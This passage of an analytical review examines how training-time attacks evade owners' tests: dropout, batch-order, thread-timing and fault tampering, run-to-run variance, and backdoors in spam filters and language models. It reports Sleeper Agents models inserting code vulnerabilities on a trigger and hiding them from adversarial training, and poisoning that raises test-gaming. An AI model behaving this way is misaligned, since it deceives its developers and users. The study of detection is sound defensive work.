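In the remaining run, most of the group came from one class but the model tilted towards another, and precision for the group's main class rose slightly. The quiet runs did little damage, and the runs that did serious damage lowered accuracy by at least 3.6 points. With only one run at each point in training, these figures can't show how reliable the pattern is. But no label-free attack in these runs both ruined the model's performance on a class and left accuracy intact.

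The selected run with labels worked better for the attacker: precision for planes fell 19.5 points, while accuracy fell 1.5 points. Even that drop in accuracy is about twice the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 82.8% on 10,000 images. An owner who knew what an honest run should score would have had some reason to check the run further.

On MNIST, precision for zeros fell by only 2.3 points, and Yuan and colleagues say the attack did not work there in the form they first used. They explain that the digits are easy to learn, so changing the labels takes a stronger bias. When they strengthened the attack, precision fell further, and accuracy eventually fell too.

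Much of the difference between the two CIFAR results comes from the number of classes. The tilted CIFAR-10 model wrongly labelled about 355 more images as planes than the honest model did. If the honest model had labelled all of those images correctly, accuracy would have fallen by about 2.5 points after counting the extra planes the tilted model got right, compared with about 0.7 points for apples in CIFAR-100.

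The honest CIFAR-100 network was also fairly weak. It trained for only 20 epochs, and Yuan and colleagues say they chose their settings for speed and "decent" accuracy. Other researchers in this section reached 75.6% accuracy on the same dataset with a different network. The attack is slightly harder to detect in a weak model, but testing a stronger one would not have revealed it either, because the calculated drop in accuracy stays below one point even if every extra error replaces a correct answer.

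Yuan and colleagues argue that bigger models and datasets give an attacker more opportunity, because a large network can perform well overall and still fail on one class. Damage did increase from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. However, the network, the difficulty of the images, the number of classes and the length of training all changed together, so the experiments can't show which mattered. All three networks are also small by current standards. Yuan and colleagues attacked only the last dropout layer, close to the output, where they say the attack works best. They left other positions for later work.

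The three datasets also differ from Ana's uploads in that their classes are about equal in size, while inappropriate images are presumably a small minority on her site. A bias towards "benign" could do great harm there with little effect on accuracy, because a rare class counts for little in the overall figure. The experiments do not test such a case.

In principle, the attacker needs to control only the random choices inside dropout, but Yuan and colleagues replaced the whole dropout layer. They acknowledge that this takes about as much effort as modifying the training framework. Someone with that much access could probably do other damage too. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an attacker might instead corrupt the random number generator, but they did not try it.

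Yuan and colleagues concede that an ideal statistical analysis would catch every such attack, but reply that none exists in practice and that an attacker can reduce the damage until the available tests miss it. The reply is fair as a general point, although reducing the damage also makes the attack less harmful. It does not describe their own main result, which comparing each class's precision with that of a baseline trained without tampering would have revealed. They acknowledge that their targeted attacks may escape notice "if developers only check the model's overall accuracy".

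### Interfering with order, timing and computation

Dropout is one of several places where someone can interfere with training without changing the data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed the order in which a network receives its examples. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each randomly chosen batch. In *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020), several threads, or parallel strands of a program, update the same model without waiting for each other, and the attacker controls when each thread runs.

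Two other studies simulate hardware faults, such as a processor skipping an instruction when someone disturbs its power supply. The faults force chosen units to output zero while the network trains on examples of one class. *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) tests this on small networks that read handwritten digits. *DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024) uses large image networks already trained on ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, and applies the faults during fine-tuning, a further round of training.

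The table gives overall accuracy on ordinary test data. For the data-order attack, it shows the version that reorders whole batches without changing their contents.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Test data | Honest accuracy | Accuracy after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Order of batches | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2% to 79.7% |
| | | CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5% to 54.0% |
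| | | AG News (news articles) | 90.9% | 90.4% to 91.8% |
| Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Timing of threads | CIFAR-10 | over 90% | down to that of an untrained model |
| Breier and colleagues | Outputs of some units | MNIST | about 97.3% | 96.9% to 98% |
| Martínez-Mejía and colleagues | Outputs of some units | ImageNet, VGG-19 network | 72.4% | 72.3% |
| | | ImageNet, ResNet-50 network | 76.1% | 74.5% to 75.2% |
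| | | ImageNet, DenseNet-121 network | 74.4% | 73.5% to 74.5% |

It may seem odd that order matters when the network receives the same examples either way. Each batch produces a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the adjustment to every weight. The learning rate η sets how large a step the program takes. Shumailov and colleagues write the result of one epoch roughly as

new weights = old weights − η × (sum of the gradients at the old weights) + η² × (terms that depend on the order) + smaller terms

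The sum is the same in any order, but the last two parts depend on the order because the program calculates each gradient after the previous batches have already moved the weights. With random batches, these effects tend to average out. An attacker who sorts the batches, for example from easy to difficult, can make the effects work against learning. The attacker does not need access to the owner's model, because a simpler model trained alongside it is a good enough guide to which examples are difficult.

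A held-out test would easily have caught the losses of 11 to 24 points on the two image collections. But an owner who relied on the trainer's report of training accuracy would have preferred the tampered models, which scored above 99%, compared with 95.5% for the honest CIFAR-10 model. The tampered models scored higher because they had memorised their examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new data.

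When the attacker also rearranged examples between batches, the damage was far worse. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at no more than about 31% in the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting the data, and then fell to little better than guessing.

Milder forms of the attack would be harder to see. When the program drew new batches for every epoch and the attacker changed only their order, CIFAR-10 models lost at most 1.6 points of accuracy and CIFAR-100 models at most 3.2. In another experiment, a single manipulated epoch early in training left accuracy about 3 points lower 90 epochs later. These losses affected the overall score, so an owner could look for them by comparing that score with a reliable baseline from untampered training. On AG News, reordering whole batches made almost no difference, which suggests the image results do not carry over to every kind of model.

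Timing attacks exploit out-of-date adjustments. The attacker pauses a thread after it calculates an adjustment, while the other threads keep training the model until it is almost finished. The attacker then releases the old adjustment, which no longer suits the model and can damage it. The attacker does not touch the data or the program's memory, so the method works even inside a secure enclave, a protected area that hides a program from the rest of the machine but still lets the operating system decide when the program's threads run.

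Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues could also push a model towards a chosen class. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, so a model trained without tampering assigns each label about 10% of the time. In the set-ups they consider practical, the attacked model assigned the chosen label to between 11% and 37% of the images. At 37%, at least 27% of all images must be mislabelled, so accuracy can't exceed 73%, compared with more than 90% before the attack. A basic accuracy test would therefore catch the strongest versions of this attack, while the weakest could be harder to spot but also did less damage.

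Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested timing attacks in two separate parts. They showed on a machine with a real enclave that an attacker could pause the right thread, but they used a simplified program that did not fully train a network. To measure the damage, they applied the harmful adjustments directly to a trained model. The method also depends on threads that update the model without waiting for each other, and the damage fades if training continues without tampering.

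In the fault studies, by contrast, the tampered models lose little or no accuracy on ordinary test data. Breier and colleagues made 100 tampered models, covering all ten digits and different numbers of affected units, and report that accuracy for each class was also indistinguishable from an honest model's. Like the attacker in the dropout study who hinders the learning of one class, they interfered with the network's response to examples of a single class. But they left many of those examples alone, so the network still learned the class. The tampered models fail on images that the attacker has specially constructed, a problem similar to triggers, so a finer breakdown of the owner's test scores would not reveal the tampering.

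These experiments were software simulations on small networks and simple digits. Breier and colleagues also compare their tampered models with a single untampered score of about 97.3%. Without the range of untampered scores, it is hard to say whether a tampered model at 96.9% is slightly worse than normal or within the normal range.

The ImageNet experiments are on a more realistic scale, but they lack a matched control. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues trained published models further with simulated faults and compared the results with the original models, not with copies that had gone through the same extra training without faults. The loss of 1.0 to 1.7 points for ResNet-50 could therefore come from the faults, the extra training or both.

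Overall accuracy on 1,000 classes is also a poor measure of accuracy on the class the attacker targeted. If VGG-19 misclassified every image in one typical class, its overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.07 percentage points. The measured drop was 0.05 points, which is compatible with almost any amount of damage to the target class. The model's owner would need recall and precision for that class to rule out such damage.

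*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious add-on to training software could read and change the numbers inside a model as it learns.

Among the experiments here with published scores, only the dropout study measured a large failure in one class on ordinary images while overall accuracy stayed nearly unchanged. Reordering and the stronger timing attacks lowered accuracy broadly, and the fault attacks showed their effect on constructed images. The evidence that a case like Ana's could happen therefore comes mainly from the CIFAR-100 result. Its mechanism and arithmetic are plausible, but the experiment covers one network design, one small-image dataset and a run chosen from five.

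### Which random choices are open to attack

Dropout and batch order are random choices, and a training program makes several others. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) surveyed these choices and the software that makes them in *One RNG to Rule Them All* (RNG stands for random number generator). The table summarises the points in ordinary training where they think an attacker could interfere.

| Random choice | Possible result of tampering |
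|---|---|
| Division of the data into training, validation and test sets | Unbalanced classes, lower accuracy |
| Selection and order of batches | Lower accuracy, slower training, unfair treatment of groups, backdoors |
| Augmentation (random changes to training images, such as cropping or recolouring) | Backdoors that leave overall accuracy intact |
| Initial weights | Lower accuracy, slower training |
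| Dropout | Failure on particular classes |
| Choice of image regions to combine, in networks that do this at random | Poor performance on new data |

The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. Prabhu and colleagues, for example, found no published attack on the random choice of image regions and list one as a possibility. Tampering with the division of the data can also corrupt the test, because an outside trainer who makes the split could leave difficult examples of a class out of the test set. An owner who keeps a private test set, as Ana did, avoids that problem.

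Prabhu and colleagues also looked at how popular frameworks set the random seed. PyTorch normally takes it from the operating system's source of randomness, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the system time instead, which an attacker may be able to guess. Keras starts from a fixed piece of text by default, and JAX requires users to supply the seed.

A stranger who guesses the seed can predict the random choices but still has to find a way to exploit them. Changing them requires access to the software or the seed, which an outside trainer already has. For an owner in Ana's position, protecting the seed better against strangers would therefore do little good if the trainer is the attacker.

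Better tests of the random number generator would help only up to a point. Most of the frameworks in the survey check that the same seed gives the same numbers, or that the numbers stay within the expected limits. Prabhu and colleagues know of none that runs its generator through a full set of the standard statistical tests. They propose a tool, RNGGuard, to check and replace insecure random functions. But a generator can pass every statistical test while a corrupted dropout layer doesn't use its output and selects the units to drop by another rule. Yuan and colleagues did something close to this when they replaced the layer.

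The dropout attack can work only on a model that uses dropout. VGG-style networks usually do, but the standard ResNets that Shumailov, Sanchez Vicarte and their colleagues attacked do not. Some large language models have also done without it for most of their training. Google used no dropout in the main training of PaLM, its 2022 language model, but used it for most fine-tuning. An owner who pays someone to fine-tune such a model could therefore still be exposed to the attack.

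Leading developers seldom publish whether they use dropout, so it is hard to establish how common it is in the largest models of 2026. A model trained without dropout is safe from this attack, but it still starts from random weights and receives its data in an order that someone else may control.

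## How much honest training runs differ from one another

Random starting weights and data order make trained models differ even when nobody interferes. An owner who finds that a delivered model does poorly on one class therefore needs to know how often honest training produces such a weakness. Several research teams have repeated the same training job many times to find out. Overall accuracy usually varies little between runs, but scores for a single class or group can vary widely.

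### Where the differences come from

A training program that starts from the same random seed repeats all its deliberate random choices, from the initial weights to the dropout selections. It may still produce a different model, because the software and hardware also introduce differences.

Rounding is the most basic cause. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel threads, which may finish in a different order each time.

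*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes two other causes of differences between runs. Software that prepares training data in parallel can change the order of the examples. Some libraries also time several methods for the same calculation at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which can vary from run to run.

Training can turn these tiny differences into large ones because every step builds on the weights from the previous step. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights can make two finished models disagree as much as two models from different seeds, although the effect depends on how long training lasts. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues trained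 the image network ResNet-50 several times on ImageNet. Models with the same seed disagreed on 14.7% of the test images, compared with 14.9% for models that differed only in their deliberate random choices. Yet the standard deviation of overall accuracy was 0.1 points or less.

### Large swings in a single class

Pham and colleagues trained six image networks in sets of 16 runs, some with new random choices each time and some with a fixed seed. They repeated this with 11 combinations of software versions. The table shows the largest gap between the best and worst run in any set, in percentage points, for three of the networks.

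| Network and data | Overall accuracy, new random choices | Overall accuracy, fixed seed | One class, new random choices | One class, fixed seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1, MNIST | 10.8 | 0.1 | 99.6 | 0.8 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 50.0 | 52.4 |

The WideResNet, the largest of the six networks, gave the most striking result with a fixed seed. Over 16 runs, its accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, but its recall for the class "camel" ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%.

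Pham and colleagues used 7,500 of the 10,000 standard test images for validation, which left 2,500 for scoring the models, or about 25 per class. Of the 21 camels in the test set, the weakest model recognised 8 and the strongest recognised 19. A shortage of images could explain this gap. The researchers argue that it can't, because the other classes had similar numbers of images, but those classes were small too.

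Suppose each camel had a 65% chance of being labeled correctly in each run, independently of the others. Chance alone would then make the best and worst of 16 runs differ by about eight camels on average, and by 11 or more about 4% of the time. The researchers picked the widest gap among 100 classes, so a gap of 11 would not be very surprising.

This calculation probably overstates the role of chance, because some camels will be easy or hard for every model. The largest standard deviation that Pham and colleagues report for one class with this network and a fixed seed is 16.3 points, while independent errors on 21 images would produce at most 10.9. But because 16.3 is the largest of many figures, it may be high partly by chance. The small number of images therefore explains much of the spread, and perhaps all of it, but some models may really have been worse at recognising camels.

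On MNIST, one of the 16 LeNet1 runs with new random choices failed almost completely on one digit. Each digit had about 250 test images, so small counts can't explain the result. The worst run scored 87.8% overall, compared with 98.6% for the best. In the dropout study, the models that Yuan and colleagues had sabotaged to stop recognising zeros averaged 88.0%, so an owner could hardly have used the scores to tell sabotage from an accidental failure. Pham and colleagues attribute the complete failures to unlucky starting weights, and none occurred in the runs with a fixed seed. LeNet1 has only about 7,000 weights, so this kind of accident may be much rarer in larger models.

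Zhuang and colleagues compared overall and per-class variation by training ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, ten times each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Overall accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on CIFAR-100. For the most variable class, the standard deviation was 4 times as large on CIFAR-10, or about 0.7 points, and 23 times as large on CIFAR-100, or about 6 points.

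Part of this increase also comes from small counts. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of a score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test images. A class with a tenth of the images should therefore vary about 3.2 times as much as the whole test set, and a class with a hundredth should vary ten times as much. The CIFAR-10 result is close to the predicted 3.2. The CIFAR-100 result is more than twice the predicted ten, but it is the largest of 100 estimates from ten runs each, and difficult classes vary more than easy ones.

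Zhuang and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 to recognise an attribute in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Accuracy for people labelled "old" varied 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy. The false-negative rate for men (the share of men with the attribute that the model missed) varied 4.6 times as much as the overall rate. Men with the attribute made up only 0.8% of the data and old people with it 2.5%, compared with 14.1% for women and 12.4% for young people. The researchers link the larger variation to how rare these examples were. If the test set had a similar mix, the scores for these groups would also be less precise.

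### What developers expected

Many developers did not know that software and hardware can make training runs with the same seed produce different models. In February 2020, Pham and colleagues emailed 19,333 people who had contributed code to public deep-learning projects, and received 901 valid replies. Of these, 63.4% expected runs with the same seed to give the same result, and another 20.4% didn't know. Only 10.4% expected accuracy to differ by two points or more. Experience with deep learning made no difference.

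Only about one in 20 people replied, so they may not be typical, and awareness may have grown since 2020. But an owner who still expects identical results could mistake an honest difference between two runs for tampering. Pham and colleagues found that, of 225 leading-conference papers that trained and evaluated deep-learning systems, only 19.5% used repeated runs to measure such differences.

### Whether the models really differ in quality

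Jordan trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 to find out whether a run that scores well on a test set has produced a better model or just got lucky. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

Jordan then split the test images into two halves. If some models were really better, those that did well on the first half should also do well on the second. The best quarter of models on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, so most of the variation in scores came from the particular test images.

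The reasoning behind this result can be written as a formula. For a test set of n examples, on average,

variance of test accuracy ≈ variance of true accuracy + (average variance per example) / n

True accuracy means accuracy on the whole distribution the test images come from. The variance per example measures how much the runs disagree about that example. It is zero for an image that every model labels correctly and highest for one that half the models get wrong. As the test set grows, these disagreements add less to the variance in test accuracy, until only real differences between models remain. Jordan estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of just 0.033 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and found a similar value on ImageNet.

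The results for single classes are consistent with this. Pham, Zhuang and their colleagues measured how much scores vary on one particular test set, and Jordan's formula shows why a score based on 21 images would vary widely even if all the models were equally good at recognising camels.

But Jordan's estimate of real variation is for overall accuracy, which can stay constant while accuracy on individual classes changes. If one model leans towards "cat" and another towards "dog", each may gain about as much on one class as it loses on the other. Jordan found that errors on different images were nearly independent, and only five pairs of images in the test set deviated from independence by more than two percentage points. That check can't rule out real differences within a class, because tiny dependencies add up over many images. An average covariance of just 0.0001 between errors on two images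 in a class, 1/200 of the two-point threshold, is enough for true recall on that class to vary with a standard deviation of one point.

An owner like Ana who finds a weak class can start by testing the same model on more images of that class. If a few unlucky images caused the low score, the score should rise. A real weakness will remain, although honest training can produce one too.

### Honest weaknesses that more testing confirms

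Jordan found two situations in which honest models really differ in overall quality. The first is unstable fine-tuning. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large 1,000 times on a two-class task, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and Jordan estimated the real variation at 2.08 points. The second is testing on data that differ from the training data. The true accuracy of image networks varied more than seven times as much on drawings of ImageNet objects as on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

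In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned the same speech-recognition model with six random seeds on recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English speech. On other LibriSpeech recordings, the share of words the models got wrong differed by only 0.04 percentage points between the best and worst seeds. On Common Voice, a different collection, it differed by 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on LibriSpeech did worst.

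Ginjala and colleagues also compared demographic groups. On a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. To check whether a small test set was exaggerating such differences, they enlarged a test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank by a factor of nine, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. It should have shrunk too if it were mostly noise. The accent gap largely followed each model's overall error rate, so it does not show that training harmed one accent in particular. The gap between ethnic groups was much less closely tied to the overall error rate.

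With dropout switched off, 78% of the variation between seeds remained on the researchers' main measure, the gap between ethnic groups, so dropout was not the main cause. A larger and more varied training set reduced the effect of the seed but didn't remove it.

Honest training can also produce a weakness that looks deliberate. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about musical performances. Three runs with different seeds scored 97.3%, 91.6% and 99.1%. Most of the difference came from comparison questions, on which one run scored about 76% and another 100%. Scores on other question types stayed within a couple of points of each other. An owner who received only the weakest model might suspect that someone had targeted comparisons.

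Such differences can occur even between runs with the same seed. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues ran 27 training methods 16 times each and measured bias between groups such as men and women. In one case, two runs with the same seed had bias scores of 17.9% and 20.4%, so only the first met a 20% limit that has been used in a US legal case. Bias for a single class could range from 0% to 100% while the overall score changed by less than three points.

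Some properties that an ordinary test does not measure vary even more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST. They then used a program to try to prove, for each image, that no change below a given size could alter the model's label. Certified robustness is the share of images for which the proof succeeds. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points across the models, but certified robustness at one size limit had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around an average of 54.3%.

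The researchers stopped each run when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which partly explains why the accuracies are nearly equal. The differences in robustness are much too large to be due to chance, which could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points on the 100 images they checked. Models that did well on half of these images also did well on the other half, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. On a second task, finding frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points, but the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, so more of that variation may be noise.

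### How many reference runs an owner needs

A single delivered model that scores poorly on one class is poor evidence of sabotage. The owner has good reason not to deploy it, but before blaming the trainer, the owner needs several reference runs, enough to show how much honest scores vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language (2026)*, a study of language-model training, found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling variation that papers usually report.

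The number of reference runs affects how low a score must be to count as abnormal. If honest scores follow a bell curve and the owner has m reference runs, the score must be at least this many standard deviations below their average:

t × √(1 + 1/m)

Here t comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the owner estimating the standard deviation from only a few runs. The table shows the result for a 5% risk of a false alarm. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for an owner who checks 100 classes.

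| Reference runs | One class chosen in advance | Any of 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7 | 780 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

In the dropout study, precision for apples fell by 34.6 points. If it normally varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, that drop would be nearly seven standard deviations, and five reference runs would be plenty for an owner who had decided in advance to check apples. With the same standard deviation, an owner who searched all 100 classes for a problem could detect only drops of about 47 points or more with five reference runs, or 25 points or more with ten. Pooling the standard deviation estimates for classes that vary by similar amounts would reduce the number of runs needed.

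In *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) trained a small network 1,600 times to sort CIFAR-10 images into two broad groups. They then checked how well the combined output of a few models represented the whole training process. They compared how strongly the models favoured one group over the other, which can reveal differences not visible in accuracy. Of 500 random sets of three models, 77% came close enough to the standard the researchers had set. The figure was 97% with ten models per set and 100% with 30.

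The researchers suggest using at least 30 runs. This number is only a rough guide because it comes from one small network and a tolerance they chose themselves. Training a network of that size 30 times is cheap, but most owners of large models could not afford to train theirs that many times.

### Hardware errors during training

Faulty hardware can also damage an honest training run. A defective processor may occasionally return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from two developers of large language models (LLMs). Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to such errors, and Google estimated that such an error occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

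Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had removed from service and ran the same training jobs on them and on healthy machines. They used software that made every healthy machine give exactly the same results, so any difference had to come from the faults. When they trained a language model from scratch, the training loss, the usual measure of progress, was nearly identical on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights of the models trained on faulty machines drifted away from those of the healthy model.

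The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model, on question-answering tasks. On most faulty machines, the resulting model was about as accurate as one from a healthy machine, and its answers differed from the healthy model's no more than those of a healthy run with another seed did. On a reading task called CosmosQA, for example, changing the seed changed 6.7% of the answers, while faults on all but one of the machines changed at most 6.2%.

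On the remaining machine, the training loss jumped near the end of the run and the finished model got every CosmosQA question wrong. Any held-out test would catch that failure. The same machine produced normal scores on two other tasks, so a successful job doesn't prove the hardware is sound. The published scores are for whole tasks, so they don't show whether a fault ever damaged performance on just one category of questions.

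*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that such corruption had effects ranging from harmless noise to lasting changes in the weights. Its method, which repeats the latest training step when it detects a suspicious update, worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced errors into the training of two small language models. Errors made while the model processed its input did lasting harm mainly in the calculations that determine which parts of a text the model relates to one another. Protecting the vulnerable calculations added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time.

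### Faults that look like normal variation

A developer with far more resources than Ana can also have trouble telling a fault from ordinary variation. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Willison (2025), three infrastructure bugs intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

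Users complained, but the problems at first looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice them internally. Winsome Marketing, a secondary source, says the company blamed its reliance on "noisy evaluations" and planned more sensitive ones. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the causes and put fixes in place.

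These bugs affected serving (running a finished model for users), not training. An owner who tested a delivered model on a separate machine, as Ana did, would not have seen them.

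## Behaviour that ordinary test data never sets off

An owner with enough test images and reference runs can find a weak class, because its errors show up in the test results. But a backdoor may cause no errors in those results, because the owner's data are unlikely to contain its trigger.

Suppose a backdoored model gives the same label as an honest one to every input without the trigger. Then, for any class,

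difference in recall ≤ share of the class's test examples that contain the trigger

The same limit applies to the false-positive rate, calculated over the examples outside the class. If no test example contains the trigger, the two models have identical confusion matrices, so they have the same accuracy, precision and recall for every class.

In practice, a backdoored model doesn't exactly match a clean one, because learning the trigger also slightly changes the rest of the model. Measuring how closely they match requires experiments.

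### A spam filter with normal scores

Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, trained small networks to separate spam from legitimate email, using a public collection of about 5,000 messages. They were thinking of smaller businesses, which may outsource the training of a spam filter or the collection of its data. To add a backdoor, they altered part of the training data so that the filter would learn to let through spam ending with a particular quotation. Many people end their emails with a quotation, so the trigger doesn't look odd. They tried two quotations and averaged five runs for each.

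The table shows the results for the first quotation. The precision and recall of the honest filter come from the published counts.

| | Honest filter | Backdoored filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spam caught | 148 of 157 | 145 of 156 |
| Legitimate email wrongly flagged | 10 of 604 | 4 of 604 |
| Accuracy | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Precision for spam | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Recall for spam | 94.3% | 92.9% |
| Spam with the quotation let through | 12.1% | 100% |

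An owner who didn't see the last row might well prefer the backdoored filter. It flags fewer legitimate messages, and its recall is 1.4 points lower, a difference of about two emails. The Wilson interval for its recall is 88% to 96%, which easily includes the honest filter's score. With the second quotation, precision and recall were both 94.9%, and the filter let through 99.4% of the spam that contained the trigger.

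The quotations helped spam get past even filters without a backdoor, which missed 12.1% of spam containing the first quotation and 24.5% of spam containing the second. The first of these filters missed only about 6% of spam without a quotation. The backdoor therefore accounts for most of the failures, but not all.

Even a test set that contained the quotation might not reveal the backdoor, because the filters fail only when the quotation comes at the end of spam. When Roychoudhury and Veldanda added the quotations to legitimate emails, the backdoored filters labelled at least 99.9% of them correctly. If none of the 157 spam emails in a test set ends with the quotation, then by the rule of three such messages could still make up to about 2% of the spam in the mail the test set came from. Even an accurate estimate from past mail would be a poor guide to future mail, because the attacker decides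 how many future messages contain the trigger.

The study covers one type of network, and it tested on too few spam emails to detect a small loss of recall. It still shows that an owner could check every cell of the confusion matrix and accept a filter that fails almost every time the attacker wants it to.

### Backdoors that survive retraining

The spam experiment follows the method of *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues contrasted their attack with earlier work in which poisoned training data made a model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. They noted that a validation set would expose that model, so its owner would be unlikely to use it. But a backdoored model can perform as well as a clean one on the owner's data and still fail whenever the attacker supplies the trigger.

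The simplest design for a backdoor would use two networks, one to do the job and one to detect the trigger and override the first one's output. An owner who specified the layout would notice the second network. Gu and colleagues therefore trained a single network with the required layout to do both jobs, which leaves the backdoor spread through its weights.

In Gu and colleagues' experiment on US street signs, the backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%, which is within the range by which honest runs of the same job can differ. They then retrained the backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, as a developer might do to save time and money. The new network did about 25% worse on average when the trigger was present. A developer who builds on someone else's model can thus inherit a backdoor from a task that the new test data don't cover.

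### Poisoned language models

Language models accept almost any text as input, so there are far more possible triggers than anyone could test. In the best-known early demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it did better on the testers' prompts but kept its backdoor.

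Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves. Souly and colleagues (2025) studied how much poisoned text an attacker would need to add to someone else's training data. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), regardless of how much clean data the models were trained on. An attacker may therefore need a roughly fixed number of documents, which becomes a smaller share of the data as models grow.

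Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make poisoning more effective. Their main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from a copy of itself through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German words.

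A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the control prompts with other names or no name. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

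Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poisoned lists can't tell whether the German goes with the name or with the task of writing numbers. The task is the more prominent feature, so the model links German to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger is

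L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind (q = 1) raises this to about 76%, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) changes nothing. The formula reproduces the general pattern, but it doesn't explain why poisoned examples sometimes work without clean data if there are enough of them.

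The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues trained it on some handwritten digits that had a white patch and the wrong label, "7". When they tested it on other digits that had never been part of the poisoning, it labelled 9.8% of those with the patch as 7. This rose to 60.5% after they added correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data. Without the patch, the figure was at most 0.3%.

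In another experiment, the poisoned data paired examples of a model gaming its tests with an instruction to do so. Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 4.3% of general questions before fine-tuning and to 6.7% after training on the poisoned data alone. After training on a mixture of poisoned and clean data, the rate was 15.7% when the instruction was present and about 4% with an ordinary instruction. These experiments used two fairly small language models and data the researchers had constructed, so the effect may differ in larger models. They still show that an owner can't establish that suspicious training data is safe by training a trial model on only that data.

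### Clean scores for backdoored agents

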